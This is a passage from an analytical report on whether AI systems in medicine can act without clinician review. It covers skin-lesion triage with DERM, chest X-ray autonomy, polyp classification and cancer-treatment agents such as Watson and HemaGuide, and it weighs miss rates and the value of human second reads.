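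So the NHS is accepting a much higher miss rate than a screening programme would. There are some good reasons for this. Many skin cancers are basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. A patient can also see a mole change and go back to the GP, but she can't see a change inside her breast. Dermatologists miss cancers too. An analysis by the consultancy Edge Health, cited by Stanciuc, found that dermatologists were right 98.9% of the time when they ruled out melanoma face to face, compared with 99.8% for DERM at a similar rate of disease.

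Direct comparisons with dermatologists are less decisive. In one study, DERM caught 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists looking at images caught 97.0%. In another, DERM caught 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patient caught 93.8%. The first study had so few cancers that DERM's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 85% to 98%, and neither study tested for equivalence. NICE's committee correctly concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. The same document later states that evidence suggests DERM "would not miss more cancers" than a dermatologist, which is a stronger claim than these studies can support.

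Newer results look similar. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports a company study in which a version called DERM+ caught 93.7% of melanomas, 99.2% of basal cell carcinomas and all the squamous cell carcinomas. Melanoma, the deadliest of the three, has the lowest figure, which is slightly worrying.

All of these numbers depend on knowing what happened to the patients. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reported on 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals but had confirmed outcomes for only 8,571 lesions. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) criticised the study in a commentary. *Response*, a reply defending the study, conceded some attrition bias, meaning that patients who drop out of the data may differ from those who stay, but argued that this did not substantially undermine the results.

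The problem could get worse as more AI systems decide alone. If DERM discharges someone and no clinician reviews the images, a missed cancer enters the data only if the patient comes back and someone links the two visits.

### The dispute over second reads

In its August 2024 draft, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, NICE asked for more research before the NHS used DERM at all. Its committee warned that automated DERM could misdiagnose 1 in 20 melanomas and wrongly discharge the patient. A resolution panel, which hears complaints about NICE's procedures, later found that the committee had not followed the rules for early assessments. The panel decided that, under those rules, DERM qualified for use while the company gathered more evidence.

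The final guidance of May 2025 therefore allows DERM to be used for three years, with conditions. The panel relied on the committee's existing findings, so the reversal isn't evidence that DERM had become more accurate. The melanoma figure is still 95%. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

Since then, the main argument has been about the second read, in which a dermatologist checks the lesions that DERM marks for discharge. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with second reads and says they can move to autonomous use once they have "local confidence in implementation practices". It doesn't specify how many cases or what miss rate would justify this confidence.

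The best independent evidence on what second reads achieve comes from a hospital department in the North West of England. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed there. A dermatologist reviewed every discharge that DERM proposed. Reviewers looked at 311 cases, not counting images that DERM couldn't use. They confirmed 231 discharges and called in the other 80 patients. Four of those 80 had cancers that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas.

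Four in 311 is 1.3%, well above the 0.5% that the company's figure implies, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be 0.5%, and it could also be 3%. Nobody took biopsies from the 231 people who went home, so there may have been cancers that both DERM and the reviewer missed.

Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that ending human review may be premature. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read, so 311 second reads would cost about £5,300, or £1,300 per cancer found. They would also lead to 76 appointments for people without cancer. One cancer per 20 appointments is nearly as good as the 1 in 17 among ordinary urgent referrals, so on these figures I would keep the second read.

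In *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, Skin Analytics argues for dropping second reads. It estimates that this would save a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000. NICE's outside assessors thought that a second read might raise sensitivity from 95% to 98%, which would find at most 18 more of the 600 cancers. That is at most one cancer for every 50 appointments, whereas using the same 900 appointments for people still waiting to be seen would find about 54. But people in the queue will be seen eventually, while a patient with a missed cancer has been discharged. The higher estimate of the yield from second reads, 1 in 20, is based on only four cancers, so it is compatible with the estimate of 1 in 50.

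Which cases DERM can close also depends on how a hospital handles DERM's other labels. Earnshaw and colleagues found three cancers, including an invasive melanoma, among lesions that DERM had labelled actinic keratosis, a precancer. Dermatologists saw these patients because the hospital sent patients with that label to clinic. Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) lists actinic keratosis as "often but not always" going to a dermatologist. A hospital that puts these patients in a slower queue could delay a melanoma diagnosis even if DERM discharges no one.

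### Darker skin

For people with black or brown skin, NICE wants a healthcare professional to review DERM's decisions, and NHS England recommends a second read throughout the three years. In the company's data, DERM has missed no cancers in these patients, but there are very few cancers to miss. Black and Asian patients account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in Britain, and 0% and 1% of participants in the two comparative studies had black skin.

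A test that missed none of 50 cancers could still have a miss rate of up to about 6%, by the rule of three. Skin Analytics says DERM has now found more than 25,000 cancers. If 0.5% of those, or about 125, were in Black and Asian patients, and DERM missed none of them, its miss rate in these patients could still be as high as 2.4%.

The company calls NICE's caution understandable but stresses that the guidance isn't binding. It also told NICE that clinicians, too, are less accurate on darker skin. If so, a second read by a clinician protects patients with darker skin less than it protects others. But it adds little work, since only 2% to 4% of patients need one because of their skin tone, and the company's platform can send them to a clinician automatically. The argument for keeping the second read until there are more data seems strong.

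Skin Analytics has extended autonomy to an earlier stage of care. *DERM Zero enables clinical grade skin check on smartphone* (O'Shea, 2026) describes a version for GP surgeries that uses an ordinary phone and marks harmless lesions as needing no further action. A smaller share of patients there will have cancer than in hospital, so a larger share of its all-clears will be right even if the software is no better. But the NHS accuracy figures come from magnified images taken in hospital, so they can't show how well DERM Zero works without magnification.

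### Can software report normal chest X-rays alone?

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. This is harder than filtering mammograms, because a chest X-ray can show pneumonia, fluid, an enlarged heart or dozens of other problems as well as cancer. The software reports an X-ray as normal only if it finds none of these, and radiologists report the rest.

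*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of such software. On average, the software caught 97.8% of abnormal films and could close 42.3% of all films on its own. The review calls 42.3% a weighted average, but it is the simple mean of the percentages in its table. Weighted by the number of films, the average would be about 77%, mainly because of two very large studies.

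Neither average helps a hospital much, because the results depend heavily on which patients get the X-rays. The last column below shows the share of films closed by the software that were abnormal.

| Where the films came from | Share of films closed | Sensitivity | Abnormal films per 10,000 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive checks, Moscow | 55% | 99.9% | 9 |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 72% | 96.2% | 8 |
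| General population, India | 99.8% | 66.7% | 10 |
| Health screening, South Korea | 43% | 97.2% | 71 |
| Hospitals, Netherlands | 53% | 92.0% | 203 |
| Hospital, Singapore | 29% | 97.6% | 499 |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 9% | 99.1% | 769 |

The Indian software missed a third of abnormal films, but so few people in that study had anything wrong that a film it closed was about as likely to be normal as one closed in Moscow. The software tested in Denmark, ChestLink, caught almost all abnormal films, but 10 of the 130 films it closed were abnormal. The review lists ChestLink as closing 28% of films, which is actually the share of normal films it closed.

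The original radiology reports in the Danish study picked up only 72.3% of the abnormal films and missed about 300, compared with the software's ten. Some of those abnormalities may have been too trivial for a radiologist to mention, but the comparison still favours the software.

The review counted any abnormality and left out studies of a single disease, so its pooled sensitivity doesn't measure how well the software detects lung cancer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 abnormal films show lung cancer. Software with 97.8% sensitivity would close 22 of the 1,000 as normal, and in principle those could include all 20 cancers. That is very unlikely, but faint cancers are more likely than obvious pneumonias to be among the 22.

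The studies also fail to count some of these cancers because they mostly used radiologists' reports as the reference standard. A small tumour that both the radiologist and the software overlooked therefore counts as a correct all-clear. Researchers could find such tumours only by following up the patients, as screening programmes do to find interval cancers.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the software is ready for clinical use, although they rate the certainty of their evidence as low. They rely most on the Moscow study, which several of them carried out. It reported a 43.7% cut in costs. It also reported no false alarms among 315,201 normal films, which is hard to believe. Vasilev and colleagues also propose having two programs read each film and sending it to a radiologist if either program flags it. They expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors. It would probably catch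 some, but two programs trained on similar films may well miss the same faint tumour.

### Why pathologists still sign

In 2021 the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, which marks the area on a prostate biopsy slide most likely to contain cancer. The pathologist still examines the slide and makes the diagnosis. Other programs suggest a grade, which the pathologist can change.

One reason for this caution is that cancer is common among men who have a prostate biopsy. If 400 of 1,000 men have cancer, software that catches 98% of cancers and correctly recognises 90% of benign cases would close 548 cases as benign, 8 of which would be cancers. That is about 146 missed cancers per 10,000 closed cases. Among screened women, of whom 6 in 1,000 have cancer, equally accurate software would miss only 1.3 per 10,000 closed cases.

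Doctors also use biopsies to settle doubts about other tests. If a mammogram filter mistakenly sends a healthy woman's images for review, a radiologist or a biopsy can correct the mistake, but an error in the pathology report may go straight into the treatment plan. Ruling out cancer is only part of a pathologist's work, because treatment also depends on the cancer's type and grade.

There is no well-documented case of a laboratory reporting prostate biopsies as negative without anyone reading them. But pathology has a precedent in AutoPap, a machine that ranked cervical smears by how likely they were to be abnormal. The FDA approved it in 1998, before any of the systems above. Laboratories could report the lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of the total, without anyone looking at them. Most women who have a smear are healthy and will have another in a few years, so here too autonomy began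 with negative results in routine screening.

### Leaving or discarding small polyps

Colonoscopy is a partial exception. Endoscopists usually remove the polyps they find and send them to a pathologist, who determines which are adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. Polyps of 5 mm or less very rarely contain cancer, so specialists have proposed two ways to save the pathologist's time. The endoscopist could leave harmless-looking polyps in place if they are in the lowest part of the bowel, or remove small polyps and throw them away after judging their type from the image.

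In 2011, the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy set standards for leaving polyps in place and for discarding removed polyps without pathology. For polyps left in place, at least 90% of those judged harmless must not be adenomas. For discarded polyps, the date of the next colonoscopy must match the date based on pathology at least 90% of the time.

Barua and colleagues tested AI for the first purpose in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence–Based Optical Diagnosis of Neoplastic Polyps during Colonoscopy* (2022), on 892 small polyps in Norway, Britain and Japan. Endoscopists recognised 90.4% of the polyps that could become cancerous with AI and 88.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the polyps they judged harmless, about 7% could become cancerous when they used AI, compared with about 9% when they didn't. Both rates meet the 90% standard. The AI mostly made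 endoscopists more confident, raising the share of high-confidence judgements from 74% to 93%.

In the randomised trial *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (2024), Djinbachian and colleagues tested software that classified polyps of up to 5 mm with no input from the endoscopist. The software classified 77% of these polyps correctly and endoscopists with AI support classified 72% correctly, which is not a significant difference. The software's classifications led to the correct date for the next colonoscopy in 91.5% of patients, against 82.1% for the assisted endoscopists. The dates were more accurate than the diagnoses because they also depend on the number and size of the polyps, so misclassifying one polyp often doesn't change the date.

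Discarding polyps based on the software's diagnosis alone would depart from the pattern of letting AI act alone to rule out disease, because the software would also be diagnosing adenomas, with no pathologist to confirm them. A mistake would usually mean that the patient's next colonoscopy was a few years too early or too late, which may be why specialists are willing to consider the practice. A discarded polyp can't be examined again, so a hospital that adopted this practice would need to keep sending some polyps to the laboratory to find out how often the software was wrong.

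## Can AI agents choose cancer treatments?

AI agents can draft treatment recommendations that match a tumour board's decision in about four cases out of five. It is less clear how many of the mismatches would harm patients, and nobody has yet shown that patients do better when their doctors use an agent. A treatment recommendation is also harder to check than an all-clear, because a missed cancer usually shows up later, while nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on a different treatment.

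### What went wrong with Watson

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology around 2014. The software took a patient's details and sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, helped train it. In Fortune (2018), IBM said that the software covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used the company's oncology and genomics products.

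Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT, found that Watson fell well short of IBM's promises. STAT later saw internal IBM slides from mid-2017 that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the text of that report in the AI Incident Database, the slides attributed these mostly to Watson's training. The trainers had used a small number of "synthetic" cases, meaning invented patients, and had relied on a few specialists for each type of cancer instead of "guidelines or evidence". Gizmodo Australia describes one case in which Watson suggested chemotherapy plus bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal haemorrhage, for a man with severe bleeding.

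According to Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the unsafe advice came from system testing and never went to real patients. That is a fair defence of the bevacizumab example, since tests exist to find such errors, but a weaker defence of training the system on invented cases. Specialists who invent cases will tend to invent the patients they expect and give them the treatments they favour, so a hospital in Seoul receives advice based on the habits of one New York hospital.

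Agreement with Watson varied widely from place to place. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of this agreement and gave a range of 23.2% to 95.83%, although its own table includes a lower figure of 11.9% for 42 Chinese patients with stomach cancer. Many of the high figures use a generous definition, which counts a treatment as a match even if Watson listed it only "for consideration". In an Indian study of 638 patients with breast cancer, agreement was 93%, but Watson recommended the board's choice in only 62% of cases. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) used the same definition to pool nine studies.

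Some disagreements had little to do with medical reasoning. Watson's recommendation matched the board's for only 27.5% of 102 Chinese patients with metastatic breast cancer. About 30 of the 74 disagreements arose because CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that stop cancer cells from dividing, were not yet available in China. In another 32, Watson recommended a single chemotherapy drug and the board preferred a combination.

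Other disagreements are harder to excuse. Watson's knowledge was supposed to come largely from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. But in a study of 1,977 Chinese patients with breast cancer, doctors attributed a third of the disagreements to Watson departing from those guidelines. This fits the complaint in IBM's slides.

Watson also went out of date. In South Korea, its concordance for metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the health system began to pay for biologic drugs, because Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy. This drop followed a change in reimbursement alone, whereas the mammography software in London drifted when the machines and patients changed.

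### From a Word document to a recommendation

An agent depends less on its training because it looks up guidelines, papers and past cases when it needs them. A hospital can therefore update much of the agent's knowledge by replacing a file.

The most thoroughly tested example is HemaGuide, a blood cancer agent from Heidelberg. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. HemaGuide's forerunner is the tool-using GPT-4 agent mentioned earlier. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) built that agent for several kinds of cancer data and tested it mainly on cancers of the digestive system, as reported in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*.

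HemaGuide starts with the Word document that doctors have already written for the tumour board. A language model sorts its contents into nine sections, such as the diagnosis and the clinical history. Fixed rules then recalculate the patient's risk group, since the one in the notes may be missing or out of date. The language model also rewrites the question for the board to include the relevant history, other illnesses and any patient preferences mentioned in the document.

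Unlike HemaGuide, which works from text, Ferber's agent used specialised tools to examine scans and tissue slides. For one invented patient, it ran a segmentation program to outline the tumour on two scans from different dates, passed the two areas to a calculator, and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. A badly drawn outline could make an effective treatment look like it had failed. For another invented patient, the agent used an image model to confirm a suspected mutation from a tissue slide, then looked up the mutation in OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations.

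HemaGuide's main tool assesses mutations. It checks each one against 12 criteria, using eight databases, and adds up points:

| Points | Classification |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Oncogenic (drives the cancer) |
| 6 to 9 | Likely oncogenic |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain |
| −6 to −1 | Likely benign |
| −7 or less | Benign |

If a mutation gets at least 6 points, the agent searches the medical literature for treatments. One patient, whose plasma cell leukaemia had progressed after several treatments, had a mutation in the BRAF gene that scored 9. The search found a trial of drugs that block BRAF and a related protein, and the agent's recommendation matched the board's.

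HemaGuide never classified an oncogenic mutation as benign in a test of 70 mutations, as the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) stresses in its announcement, *New AI System Provides Treatment Recommendations for Complex Blood Cancers*. But the published accuracy figures imply that it classified about 4 of the 33 oncogenic mutations as uncertain. It would not have searched for treatments for those mutations, so a patient could also miss a useful drug this way.

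The agent then chooses how to answer. If a guideline covers the case, the agent puts the whole treatment flowchart into the language model's prompt, and the model has to state which branches it followed. For harder cases, the agent also searches more than 2,000 past board discussions. To find similar patients, it turns each clinical history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It discards matches below a set similarity, and the language model ranks the rest by how similar the patients' previous treatments were. The agent also looks for recent trials, reviews and conference papers. If it finds nothing relevant, it still answers but warns the doctor that the answer has no evidence behind it.

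Finally, it drafts a recommendation with reasons and keeps a log of each step for the clinicians to check. The whole process takes a median of 39 seconds on one powerful desktop computer inside the hospital. Mirco Friedrich, who led the study, says in the DKFZ announcement that the treating physician always makes the final decision.

The team ran 15 cases through 11 versions of the system to find out which parts matter. The language model alone matched the board in none of them, and the full agent matched it in 13. Adding only the flowcharts was enough to match the board in all five cases that a guideline covered, but in only one of the five advanced cases. Adding past cases, literature and the rewritten question instead of the flowcharts raised the number of advanced cases matched to four. There were only five cases of each kind, but the differences are large.

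### Twenty invented patients, then 619 real ones

Ferber and colleagues tested their agent on 20 simulated patients. It made 56 of the 64 tool calls that the cases required. Four experts judged its answers paragraph by paragraph, and rated 223 of 245 paragraphs correct, 16 wrong and 6 (2.4%) harmful. But each patient's doctor gets a whole answer, so if the six harmful paragraphs were in six different answers, 30% of the patients had harmful advice in their plans.

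The agent also covered 87.2% of the points the experts expected, against 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. Part of that gap reflects the agent's tools, because a model without them cannot measure a tumour on a scan. The references were the weakest part of its answers. Of 257, the experts found 59 irrelevant to the claim they were meant to support and 4 wrong, which makes an answer slower to check.

HemaGuide was tested on real patients, with two haematologists comparing each of its recommendations with the board's decision. They awarded up to 4 points for the drugs, 2 for the aim of treatment, such as cure or relief of symptoms, and 4 for dosing and allowance for the patient's risks. A total of 8 or more counted as concordant, so a recommendation with full marks for drugs and aim could lose half the points for dosing and risks and still pass.

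HemaGuide agreed with the board in 454 of 555 cases (81.8%) from Munich University Hospital, which did not contribute to the system's case memory. Agreement was 90.9% for myeloma and related diseases and 79.2% for lymphomas. In a one-month silent trial in Heidelberg, HemaGuide made its recommendations the day before each meeting, and the board decided without seeing them. The system and the board agreed in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 90%.

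Zoller and colleagues call the 64 cases "unselected", but they left out 28 of the board's 92 cases that month because the diagnostic information was incomplete, the discussion was only about images, or the board had only recommended a clinical trial. In Munich, 150 of 705 cases were excluded for similar reasons. A real board has to deal with these patients too, and a trial may be the best option for someone who has run out of standard treatments.

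HemaGuide also seems to help less experienced doctors. Four residents working alone matched the board in about 60% of 30 difficult cases, and came close to senior doctors with the agent's support. In a separate test on 45 cases, raters gave the agent's answers an average of 4.22 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for the same language model on its own. The DKFZ announcement describes these raters as experienced haematologists, but the paper's methods section lists them as four residents, one in the first year of training.

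### The eleven disagreements

In the silent trial, HemaGuide's recommendation differed from the board's for 11 patients. Hospitals mainly need to know how those patients would have fared if their doctors had followed the agent.

Zoller and colleagues classify 4 of the 11 as alternative regimens, meaning treatments that fit the guidelines but differ in detail from the board's choice. The other 7 fall into more concerning categories, which across all the tests include too much treatment, too little treatment, a missed contraindication (a reason why a patient shouldn't have a drug), a wrong stage, and errors in the agent's workflow. Some of the 7 may have been harmless. If all were harmful, the rate would be 11%, and the true rate could be as high as 21%.

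Even without a harmful error, 64 cases would be too few to show that the agent is safe. By the rule of three, the harmful error rate could still be almost 5%. The earlier example required 1,000 plans without a harmful error to justify ending review. At 64 usable cases a month, Heidelberg would need about 16 months to collect that many.

The larger Munich test has the same problem. HemaGuide disagreed with the board in 101 cases. About 58 of these were alternative regimens, which leaves about 43, or nearly 8% of all the patients. Zoller and colleagues attribute the alternative regimens to normal differences between hospitals, which is plausible for Munich. But HemaGuide did no better in Heidelberg, where it could use the hospital's own flowcharts and past decisions, so differences between hospitals probably don't explain most of the disagreement.

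The team found only two hallucinations by HemaGuide in 664 cases from all three tests. They defined hallucinations as fabricated drugs, clinical facts or treatment histories. This is a real improvement on earlier language models, but the count leaves out other errors, such as recommending an existing drug that the patient's kidneys can't tolerate.

These figures don't show whether HemaGuide was ever better than the board, because the scoring counts every difference against the agent. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a study that did compare the quality of AI and board recommendations. A hospital in Hyderabad gave 106 real cases to both its tumour board and ChatGPT, running GPT-4 or GPT-5. They agreed fully on the main question in 58 cases, partly in 35 and not at all in 13. Of the 35 partial matches, the AI's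 recommendation was judged preferable in 21 and the board's in 14.

A split that uneven would happen by chance about three times in ten, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT was better. But it suggests that a substantial share of the mismatches in such studies are not the AI's mistakes. Agreement was highest on the aim of treatment and lowest on drugs and further tests, where doctors have the most options.

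### Invented cases get better marks

Other recent tests give very different impressions of how good these systems are, largely because they use different patients and different ways of scoring.

*Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (Spiess, Zitu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable results. It evaluated OncoBrain, a commercial platform, at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. OpenAI's GPT models wrote the case descriptions, which clinicians then edited for realism. Specialists, other physicians and advanced practice providers completed 173 reviews and gave OncoBrain's treatment plans average scores of 4.56 to 4.70 out of 5 for matching the evidence and guidelines.

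These are satisfaction ratings. Nobody compared the plans with a board's decisions for real patients, and the physicians had no plans from another system or a human to rate alongside them. The five specialists gave the top score for time saved in all 50 of their reviews, while the other physicians averaged 3.89. At least one physician gave the lowest possible score on the safety question. Several authors work for the company that makes OncoBrain.

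Real discussions are much harder to reproduce. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 611 cases from tumour board meetings that hospitals and others had posted on YouTube. Each model received the case summary and slides, then had to simulate the meeting and reach a conclusion. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 5 for agreement with the real board. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored lower.

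One of the recorded meetings shows why several specialists discuss a case together. The board was considering more radiation for a man with prostate cancer until the radiation oncologist pointed out that the patient had already received 71.8 gray, a large dose, in the same area. The board decided to monitor him instead.

The low scores should be treated with some caution, though. Another language model marked the answers, and Li and colleagues have not yet compared its marks with clinicians' marks. The recorded discussions lasted a median of 17 minutes per case, compared with the 2 to 4 minutes that Brülhart and colleagues cite for ordinary boards, so the cases were probably unusually difficult or suited to teaching. Models that wrote more also tended to score higher. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that longer discussion helps, but a longer answer is also more likely to mention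 whatever the board decided.

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Anjos de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) used 72 real patients from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil. For each patient, a language model that had seen the oncologist's decisions wrote roughly 15 marking criteria, each worth from −10 to +10 points. A recommendation's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. For example, if a plan could earn 10 points for the right hormone therapy and 10 for the right operation, but gets only the hormone therapy right and loses 5 points for unnecessary chemotherapy, it scores 5 out of 20, or 0.25.

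The best system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.594. A plan can lose points for leaving out a minor test, so the score isn't the percentage of patients who got the right treatment. But an oncologist who read a top system's answers found problems including missing or incorrect recommendations, outdated claims and overconfidence. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues consider such systems "insufficient for unsupervised clinical use".

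They also tested whether giving an agent more tools and autonomy improves its recommendations. The best design was the most autonomous, in which the main agent created its own helpers and a separate agent checked the facts. But in other combinations, adding tools or autonomy made the recommendations worse. HemaGuide gained far more from its tools, perhaps because Heidelberg's flowcharts and past cases predict the board's decisions better than anything on the open web.

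| Test | Language model | Patients | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forerunner agent | GPT-4 | 20 invented | Experts' judgement | 91.0% of paragraphs correct |
| HemaGuide, Munich | gpt-oss-120b | 555 real | Board's decision | 81.8% concordant |
| HemaGuide, silent trial | gpt-oss-120b | 64 real | Board's decision | 82.8% concordant |
| Hyderabad | GPT-4 or GPT-5 | 106 real | Board's decision | 54.7% full and 33.0% partial agreement |
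| OncoBrain | Several general-purpose models | Invented, then edited | Clinicians' ratings | About 4.6 out of 5 for matching guidelines |
| OpenTumorBoard | Gemini 3.7 Flash (best of 14) | Real, from recordings | Board's conclusion | 2.78 out of 5 |
| Curitiba | Claude Opus 4.8 (best) | 72 real | Oncologists' decisions | 0.594 out of 1 |

The results in this table are not a sound basis for ranking the models. HemaGuide, which runs on a fairly small model that anyone can download, has the best result on real patients, but its marking scheme was easier than some of the others. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, which may well do better.

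Results can depend as much on the method of testing as on the model. The review by Wu, Aseem and colleagues includes three German studies that each tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 20 breast cancer cases. The model's concordance was 50% in one study, 35% to 50% in another and 83% in the third.

### Agreeing with the board is not the same as being right

An agent that agrees with the board 82% of the time could be better or worse than the board at choosing treatments. Suppose each patient has one best treatment and the board finds it 90% of the time. If the board is right in every disagreement, the agent is right for only 72% of patients. If the disagreements include all of the board's mistakes, and the agent gets those patients right, the agent is right for 92%.

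The 82% figure is even harder to interpret because real patients often have several reasonable options. Two boards can disagree about the same patient, and Zoller and colleagues acknowledge that little data links boards' recommendations to patients' long-term outcomes. An agent can't be expected to agree with a board more often than another good board would. To know whether 82% is high or low, researchers would need to send the same cases to a second board and count how often the two boards agree.

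High concordance may also just mean that the cases were easy. EasyOncology, a program that follows a decision tree, agreed with the board on 99% of 1,873 prostate cancer cases without using a language model. With a similar program called Oncoguide, 92% of the disagreements about colorectal cancer arose where the guideline contained no recommendation. So concordance is highest in the cases where doctors least need an agent. When there is no recommendation to follow, the board relies on judgement, and its decision is a less reliable standard.

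An agent that learns from a tumor board can also learn its mistakes. If a hospital's past cases include chemotherapy for patients who were too frail for it, an agent that retrieves those cases may repeat the error, and its concordance with the board will go up. But a system that isn't updated can lose most of its concordance in a few years, as South Korea's experience with Watson shows. An agent that relies on cases from 2024 and 2025 will need new ones as treatments change.

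Concordance also doesn't measure whether a treatment fits the patient's preferences. Two people with the same lymphoma may reasonably choose differently if one treatment offers a better chance of survival and the other spares them months of side effects. HemaGuide can take a preference into account only if someone has asked the patient and recorded the answer. If the board didn't know the preference either, a recommendation that the patient will refuse can still count as concordant.

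Even studies that measured survival can mislead. In a Chinese study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's recommendations survived for an average of 30.0 months and the others for 16.4. But doctors often depart from standard treatment because a patient is too ill for it, and such patients die sooner whatever the software recommends. Wu, Aseem and colleagues raise a similar concern about a study of colorectal cancer, in which patients with advanced disease had poorer survival and their treatment matched the software's recommendations less often.

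### The trial that nobody has run

Some tumor boards already use AI while they deliberate. In CancerNetwork's *How Is AI Already Being Used in Blood Cancer Tumor Boards?*, Matthew Matasar of Rutgers Cancer Institute describes using tools such as OpenEvidence, which retrieves medical literature, during live meetings. The University of Michigan's *AI powered smart patient retrieval could transform tumor board decision making* (2026) proposes that hospitals digitise their board records so that software can find similar patients, with human review, estimates of uncertainty and audit trails as safeguards.

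Agents may be useful in cancer care even if they never choose a treatment. MATE, an older program used by British breast cancer teams, identified 61% more patients eligible for clinical trials than the teams did alone. A doctor can check such a suggestion quickly, and a wrong one does little harm.

To show that an agent improves treatment, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to boards with and without it, then compare survival, side effects and quality of life. Friedrich's team is preparing a clinical trial of HemaGuide to study quality of care and long-term outcomes.

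Such a trial would have to be large, because the agent and the board agree about most patients. Suppose 70% of patients survive two years on the board's treatment, and following the agent would raise this to 80% for the 18% of patients about whom the two disagree. Two-year survival among all patients would then rise by only 1.8 percentage points. A trial would need about 10,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

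A more efficient design would randomise only the patients about whom the agent and the board disagree. On the same assumptions, it would need about 300 patients in each group. Finding them would require roughly 3,300 board cases, or three years' worth at Heidelberg's rate. In practice it would take longer, because doctors could ethically randomise a patient only if they considered both treatments acceptable. Before such a trial, independent specialists could review the disagreements without knowing which recommendation came from the agent. This would be much cheaper than a trial and would at least show how many of the agent's disagreements with the board were dangerous.

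## Who approves automated radiotherapy plans?

A radiation oncologist approves each radiotherapy plan before treatment, usually with a medical physicist, even when software has produced almost all of it. Human approval has lasted partly because checking a plan takes much less time than making one. By contrast, to check a mammogram filter, a radiologist has to read the mammogram, which uses up the time the filter saved.

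### From scan to beam

Planning starts with a CT scan. The oncologist outlines the healthy organs that radiation could damage and the target, which is the tumour plus nearby tissue where cancer cells may have spread unseen. The target gets a margin of a few millimetres because organs move and patients don't lie in exactly the same position at every session. The oncologist also sets the dose. For prostate cancer this might be 60 gray (the unit of radiation dose), with no more than 3% of the rectum receiving that much.

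Planning software then searches for beam shapes and strengths that meet these goals. A physicist checks the plan, and the machine delivers the dose in several sessions, often over weeks.

| Step | What software can do | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Outline organs and target | Draw most healthy organs and some targets | Oncologist |
| Set dose and margins | Offer default values | Oncologist |
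| Optimise the beams | Produce the whole plan | Oncologist and physicist |
| Check the plan | Recalculate the dose | Physicist |
| Deliver the dose | Move the machine and shape the beam | Radiation therapists, who position the patient and run the session |

AI is best established in outlining. *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* reports that outlining healthy organs by hand for head and neck cancer took a median of 55 minutes, while reviewing and correcting the AI's outlines took 17. The net saving was 28 minutes after counting the software's processing time.

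The remaining 17 minutes of review are probably still worthwhile. Under the earlier review rule, if a harmful error counts as a loss of 10,000 minutes and reviewers catch half of these errors, a 17-minute review is worthwhile when more than about 1 in 300 sets of outlines contains one. Current software probably makes harmful errors more often than that. Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* that it still sometimes draws outlines in the wrong part of the body. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, 15.8% of oesophagus outlines in typical patients failed a visual check because their edges were too irregular. Many such errors are harmless, since an outline far from the beam hardly affects the dose, but review would be worthwhile even if only one in 40 of them did harm.

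In *Three discipline collaborative radiation therapy (3DCRT) special debate*, Kang, Korreman and colleagues argue that reviewing takes less and less work as models improve, but acknowledge that current guidelines still require an expert to oversee every AI outline.

### The Therac-25 accidents

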